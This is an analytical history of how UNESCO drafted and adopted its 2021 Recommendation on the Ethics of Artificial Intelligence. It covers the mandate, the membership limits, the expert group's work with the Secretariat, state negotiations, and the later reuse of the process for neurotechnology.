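In the first clause, the Conference decided that it was "timely and relevant" for UNESCO to prepare an instrument on the ethics of AI in the form of a recommendation. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) quotes the adopted wording.

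The second clause asks the Director-General to ensure enough consultations between governments. The draft clause specified that these should be in person, but the rapporteur's account of the adopted clause omits this condition, and governments negotiated the text online in 2021, during the pandemic. The first formal session, in April, covered only a small part of the text, and UNESCO relied on the clause to add twelve days of consultations, in which governments worked through more than 300 amendments.

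In the third clause, the Conference invites the Director-General to submit the draft text to its next session, in 2021, in accordance with UNESCO's rules (UNESCO, *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

The Conference settled the text's form and deadline, and left the Director-General a great deal of freedom over the first draft. The draft resolution does not define AI or endorse COMEST's twelve principles. A group of independent experts is mentioned only in a proposed roadmap attached to 40 C/67, not in the draft resolution.

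Later descriptions made the resolution sound more ambitious than its draft. In 2020 UNESCO told its experts that the Conference had "confirmed the unique perspective of UNESCO" on AI ethics, given its universal membership and wide expertise. This argument appears in the Director-General's study but not in the draft resolution. Unless the Conference added it to the preamble, UNESCO was attributing its own argument to its Member States. The UN System Chief Executives Board (2020), which brings together the heads of UN organizations, recorded a committee chair describing the mandate as one for a "multi-stakeholder, multicultural, multidisciplinary and pluralist" process. These ideas came up in the discussion at UNESCO's Executive Board, but the draft's operative clauses mention only consultations between governments.

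### How universal was UNESCO?

UNESCO's best argument for taking on AI ethics was that almost every country was a UNESCO member. In the programme of the WSIS Forum in April 2019, it wrote that no global ethical framework or principles for AI existed. That claim became harder to maintain after the OECD's members and six other countries adopted the OECD principles on AI on 22 May. In June, the G20 agreed on principles drawn from them, which brought in China, India and Russia.

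In September the Council of Europe, the human rights organization that then had 47 member states, created a committee to study whether AI needed a legal framework. This was closer to what Hochschild had wanted. The committee's work led to a binding treaty, which opened for signature in 2024.

| | OECD principles | Council of Europe committee | UNESCO recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States taking part in 2019 | 42 | 47 members, plus observers | 193 members |
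| Intended result | Non-binding principles | Study of a possible legal framework | Non-binding recommendation |
| United States | Adopted the principles | Observer | Not a member |
| China | Outside, but agreed to the G20 version | Outside | Member |

UNESCO had by far the widest membership. Most African countries, for example, had no part in writing the OECD or G20 principles but could negotiate and vote on a UNESCO text as equals.

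The United States and Israel left UNESCO at the end of 2018, two months before COMEST finished its study. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, therefore had no vote when the Conference ordered the recommendation in 2019 or when it adopted the text in 2021, though it followed the 2021 negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in July 2023 and gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, according to MEXT's *ユネスコ（UNESCO）の動向と我が国の協力について* (2025).

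American companies must obey the law wherever they operate, so other governments could still apply the recommendation to them. But the United States government, which has the most direct power over those companies, had no duty to submit the text to its own authorities or to report on it. The 2021 rapporteur's phrase "almost universal membership" is therefore more accurate than "universal", the word used in Azoulay's study.

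Member States also need staff and expertise to take part, which membership does not provide. Only 48 of them, about a quarter, sent UNESCO written comments on the 2020 draft. In 2021, 102 sent representatives to the negotiations, still more than twice the number of countries that had adopted the OECD principles.

### UNESCO's answer on duplication

Azoulay answered the worry about duplication partly by pointing to UNESCO's contacts with its rivals. UNESCO was an observer in the European Commission's expert group, a member of the OECD's group and a partner in the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. Two members of the COMEST working group also had roles elsewhere. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, belonged to the OECD's group, and Hagit Messer-Yaron, an Israeli engineer, sat on the executive committee of the IEEE's ethics initiative.

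Such contacts help organizations avoid contradicting each other, but the organizations can still end up with several lists of similar principles. In 2020 UNESCO said it was the only UN agency preparing a recommendation on AI ethics that governments would negotiate. The World Health Organization was writing guidance on AI in health and the World Food Programme was working on AI in humanitarian aid, but neither effort was a substitute for a general text.

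That answer covers other UN agencies but not the OECD, which already had a general text negotiated by governments. The draft that governments received in 2021 had ten principles, many of them close to the OECD's, but it also had eleven policy areas, including education and culture. Governments still insisted during those negotiations that the recommendation should complement existing instruments and not duplicate them.

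## How the expert group's task was defined, 2019 to 2020

The draft resolution before the General Conference asked Azoulay for a recommendation without specifying who should write it. UNESCO had already planned this in document 40 C/67, dated 30 July 2019, nearly four months before the vote. The document's third annex laid out what would happen if the Conference approved the resolution. Azoulay would write to Member States in December 2019, and they would propose experts by mid-January. The chosen experts would meet for five days in April 2020 to write a first draft and for another five days in August to revise it. Specialists appointed by governments would start negotiating in April 2021.

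UNESCO seems to have added an expert group to its plan between April and July 2019. The section on working methods in the Director-General's study, which the Executive Board examined in April, covers only the steps needed to bring the question to the General Conference. In its decision that month, the Board asked for consultations between governments and did not mention independent experts.

UNESCO later cited three decisions as its authority for the group: 40 C/Resolution 37, the Board's April decision, and 207 EX/Decision 5.I.A, from the Board's autumn session. The autumn session also took place before the General Conference, and Azoulay was due to report to the Board at that session on other organizations' work on AI. It is unclear whether the Board discussed the expert group or only her report.

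The states that approved the recommendation in November could therefore have known how UNESCO planned to draft it. Some Board members had wanted a "clearly intergovernmental" process, but the roadmap made only the second half intergovernmental. Independent experts would choose the values, the principles and the order of the text before governments began to negotiate.

### The appointments of March 2020

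Azoulay appointed the 24 experts in March 2020, a month later than planned. The engineering magazine IEN Europe reported that they were women and men from diverse cultural backgrounds and all regions of the world, with extensive knowledge of the technology and ethics of AI. It did not say how many were women. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), which covered that year's negotiations, stated that Azoulay had appointed the experts on the basis of geographical balance, but did not mention gender balance.

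Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the group, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. She also belonged to an African Union panel on emerging technologies and to COMEST. Her membership gave COMEST a direct link to the group, although she was not one of the fifteen people who wrote COMEST's 2019 study. She thought there was no global instrument partly because AI affects so many sectors at once, and partly because countries differ so much in how ready they are for it.

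Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who had complained in Geneva that people kept rediscovering the same principles, was appointed to help draft UNESCO's. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* describes him as the head of a project on digital health and AI. Another member was Edson Prestes of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. *Member in the News*, a notice from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, announced that he would help prepare an "international law", but the group was drafting a recommendation, which does not have the force of law.

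According to Engineering News, the appointments lasted 24 months, much longer than the drafting was supposed to take. The members were therefore still in office when governments negotiated over their text, and the chair of the group's bureau spoke at the negotiations to explain a disputed paragraph.

Japan paid for much of this work. Bélaud's *WFEO Secretariat report* notes that Japan's education and science ministry gave special funding for COMEST's round table on AI in December 2019. UNESCO also thanked the Japanese government for financing the working document that the experts received in April 2020 and the drafting that followed. Board members had worried about using voluntary contributions to pay for standards, and a single donor supporting several stages is the kind of case they had in mind. However, there is little sign that the money gave Japan influence over the text. In the 2021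 negotiations, Japan wanted to leave open whether AI systems could ever have legal personality, but the other states kept the sentence ruling it out.

### Two drafts in six months

In its working document of 10 April 2020, UNESCO gave the group two tasks. By the end of April, it had to write a complete first draft, good enough for UNESCO to translate and send straight to governments and others. After consultations from May to July, it had to revise the draft and report to Azoulay by mid-September. Member States could observe the revision meeting. UNESCO's staff would act as the group's secretariat and finish the second draft before it went to governments.

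The group was "independent when deciding on the content and structure" of its draft, but the Member States would decide the final text through negotiations in 2021.

The pandemic changed how the group worked much more than it changed the calendar.

| Step | Plan of July 2019 | Plan of April 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | April 2020, at a five-day meeting | End of April, online | Early May, after six weeks online |
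| Consultation | May to July, with at least four meetings | May to July | June to August, online |
| Revised draft | August | Mid-September at the latest | 7 September |
| Draft sent to Member States | September | Mid-September | September |
| Negotiation between states | April and June 2021 | 2021 | April to June 2021, online |

On 27 April, three days before the first draft was due, UNESCO (2020) announced that the experts had started work on it. They had been working online since late March, and UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) is dated 15 May. The change of format may have helped them, because 24 people are more likely to agree on a text of this length in six weeks than in five days. The revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was ready on 7 September, in time to reach governments by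 the deadline in UNESCO's rules.

During the consultations the group also received joint comments from the UN system. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* records that a UN committee approved them in July 2020. UNESCO, which ran the group's secretariat, also led the drafting of these comments, working with eleven other UN bodies, including the International Labour Organization, UNICEF and the UN human rights office. Gabriela Ramos, the head of UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, moderated the meeting that approved them.

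### The Secretariat's guidance

In the working document, UNESCO's staff told the experts that it was not their job to produce an authoritative definition of AI, and that trying might be counterproductive, since the term means different things in different contexts. They said the group could instead describe what AI systems do, such as perceiving, learning and solving problems, or borrow the European Commission's short description of AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power. The staff added that some AI might not need all three.

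In its May draft, the group declined to give a single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead it described AI systems as processing information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. This has kept the text usable as the technology has changed, but legislatures that want to regulate AI have to decide for themselves which products their laws cover. States also argued over the description. In 2021 they disagreed about whether to call AI systems "technological" or "socio-technological", and agreed to use neither word.

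The Secretariat also proposed rearranging COMEST's twelve principles. Existing codes did not explain which principle should take precedence when two conflicted, and the staff thought it might help to add a small number of "foundational values" as preconditions for all the principles. Three of COMEST's principles became values under new names. Human rights became respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms, inclusiveness became "leaving no one behind", and sustainability became protection of the environment.

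They argued hardest for the environment, which other codes had neglected. They wrote that people cannot enjoy the benefits of AI without a habitable environment, and that some societies do not see human beings as separate from nature. Their example was New Zealand, where a 2017 law recognizes the Whanganui River as a legal entity. They also pointed out that the main AI methods use ever more data and therefore more energy.

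Calling these values foundational does not settle conflicts between them. In one of the Secretariat's examples, a developer needs a larger dataset to make a system less biased but would have to intrude on people's privacy to get it. The proposed scheme puts bias under "leaving no one behind" and privacy under human rights. It treats both values as foundational and does not rank them.

### Responsibility and control

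The Secretariat thought that COMEST had used the words "responsibility" and "accountability" in an unusual way, and that people often confused the two. It drew on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished four meanings of responsibility: having a role with duties attached, causing something, being liable for it, and having the mental capacity to answer for one's actions. The staff considered causation and liability the important ones for AI.

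The party that causes harm is not always the one legally liable for it. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian because of a faulty sensor, the sensor's manufacturer may have caused the accident, but the law may make the robot's operator pay. COMEST's principle of responsibility covered neither causation nor liability, since it only asked developers and companies to consider ethics. The Secretariat advised the experts to make clear which meaning of "responsibility" they intended, or to use different words.

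The experts combined responsibility and accountability into one principle. Under UNESCO's May draft, responsibility and liability for a decision based on an AI system must always ultimately rest with "AI actors", and there must be ways to audit and trace what the system did. This is much firmer than COMEST's version. But the group defined AI actors as everyone who researches, designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. In the robot case, that includes the manufacturer, the operator and perhaps the customer, and the principle does not help a court choose between them.

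COMEST had also asked for human control at all times. The Secretariat replied that this might sometimes be impossible, so the text would need to establish when control is necessary and who bears the consequences. The group accepted the objection, and its draft allows people to share control with AI systems for the sake of efficacy, provided that a human decides to do so, the sharing occurs only in "limited contexts", and humans keep ultimate responsibility.

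This replaced a rule that nobody could follow with one that is easy to satisfy. The draft does not explain what makes a context limited, although the Secretariat had asked for that explanation. Legal responsibility is also a poor substitute for control when the harm is severe, because a company can be fully liable for an AI system it cannot stop, and liability will at best compensate the victims.

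### How far the group followed the guidance

The Secretariat had considerable power to shape the draft, partly because it gave the experts an outline and they had only weeks to write. The outline, attached to the working document, had headings for the three foundational values filled in and numbered blanks for ten principles and five policy actions. The Secretariat also told the experts that they "shall" consider UNESCO and UN sources so that their results would meet UNESCO's requirements, whereas sources from other organizations "may be included". The table of possible principles listed COMEST's first.

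The Secretariat told the experts that they could rework the material or start over, and they used some of this freedom.

| The Secretariat's suggestion | The group's draft of May 2020 |
|---|---|
| No authoritative definition of AI | Followed |
| Values, then principles, then policy actions | Followed |
| Three foundational values | Kept all three and added human dignity, living in harmony and trustworthiness |
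| Gender equality as a separate principle | Not among the twelve principles, though several policy actions concern women |
| Ethics officers, possibly with a veto over projects | Companies encouraged to consider an ethics officer, with no veto |
| A short text | Longer than the 45-paragraph skeleton |

The most distinctive addition was living in harmony, the idea that every person belongs to a greater whole, which suffers when others suffer. When Britain asked in 2021 where a later version of this passage came from, it was told that the source was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are human through other people. By adding this idea, the experts gave more weight to communities, as COMEST had hoped a UNESCO text would.

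The experts also asked for continued research into the safety of "long-term AI" to avoid catastrophic harms. COMEST's study had devoted one sentence to such fears, and the main text of the working document does not discuss them. The experts placed the request under the principle of safety and security and did not make it a specific duty, but it went further than both of the texts they had started from.

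The group was thus fairly independent in what it wrote but less so in how it organized the text. Some of the Secretariat's ideas also outlasted the group's. The staff had proposed an "ethical impact assessment", in which an organization examines how an AI system could affect everyone touched by its decisions, and had suggested that UNESCO develop the method. The assessment was one element of a broader set of goals in the May draft and became the first policy area in the adopted text.

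### From the experts' draft to the adopted text

After the group delivered its revised draft, the Secretariat took over the text and spent January and February 2021 incorporating comments from 48 Member States and two observers. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021), the new version went to governments in March. It had ten principles and four values, down from twelve and six in the group's first version.

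Some of the changes strengthened the text. In May 2020 the experts wrote that transparency does not usually include sharing code or datasets. By 2021 the draft provided that transparency might include such sharing where people foresaw serious threats to human rights. States kept this provision, although Singapore warned that it could compromise privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

Elsewhere, governments were more cautious than the experts. The group had written that ethical values could "powerfully shape" legal norms, and some states feared that ethics might replace human rights law. Ruttkamp-Bloem's bureau assured them this was not the intention, but they still insisted on putting human rights law first. Russia objected to the amount of evaluation in the text and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Most states disagreed, though they had already limited UNESCO's help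 with ethical impact assessments to "interested Member States". Russia also secured the words "on a voluntary basis", which did not change the legal position.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives its adoption date as 23 November 2021. Azoulay said that states were now responsible for applying the Recommendation and that UNESCO would ask them for regular reports, according to Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021).

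The text opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to carry out such surveillance. In the working document, the Secretariat had asked the experts to consider what should happen if states did not apply the recommendation. Because the General Conference had chosen a recommendation as the form, the experts had little to offer beyond reporting and assistance. OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists methods for assessing a country's readiness and the ethical impact of AI systems as the main forms of support.

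### A second use of the same plan

UNESCO soon followed the same sequence for neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter nervous system activity. Its International Bioethics Committee had reported on the subject in 2021, much as COMEST had on AI, and the General Conference asked for a recommendation in November 2023. Azoulay then convened another Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 people. This time, UNESCO's *First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group* described the group as balanced by gender as well as geography.

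The calendar for the neurotechnology recommendation was almost identical to the roadmap of July 2019. UNESCO planned consultations from May to July 2024, a second meeting of the experts in the last week of August, a draft for governments by September and adoption at the next General Conference. The Conference adopted the recommendation in Samarkand in November 2025. UNESCO's rules still do not require a group of independent experts, but the organization has now used such groups to write the first drafts of two recommendations on new technologies.
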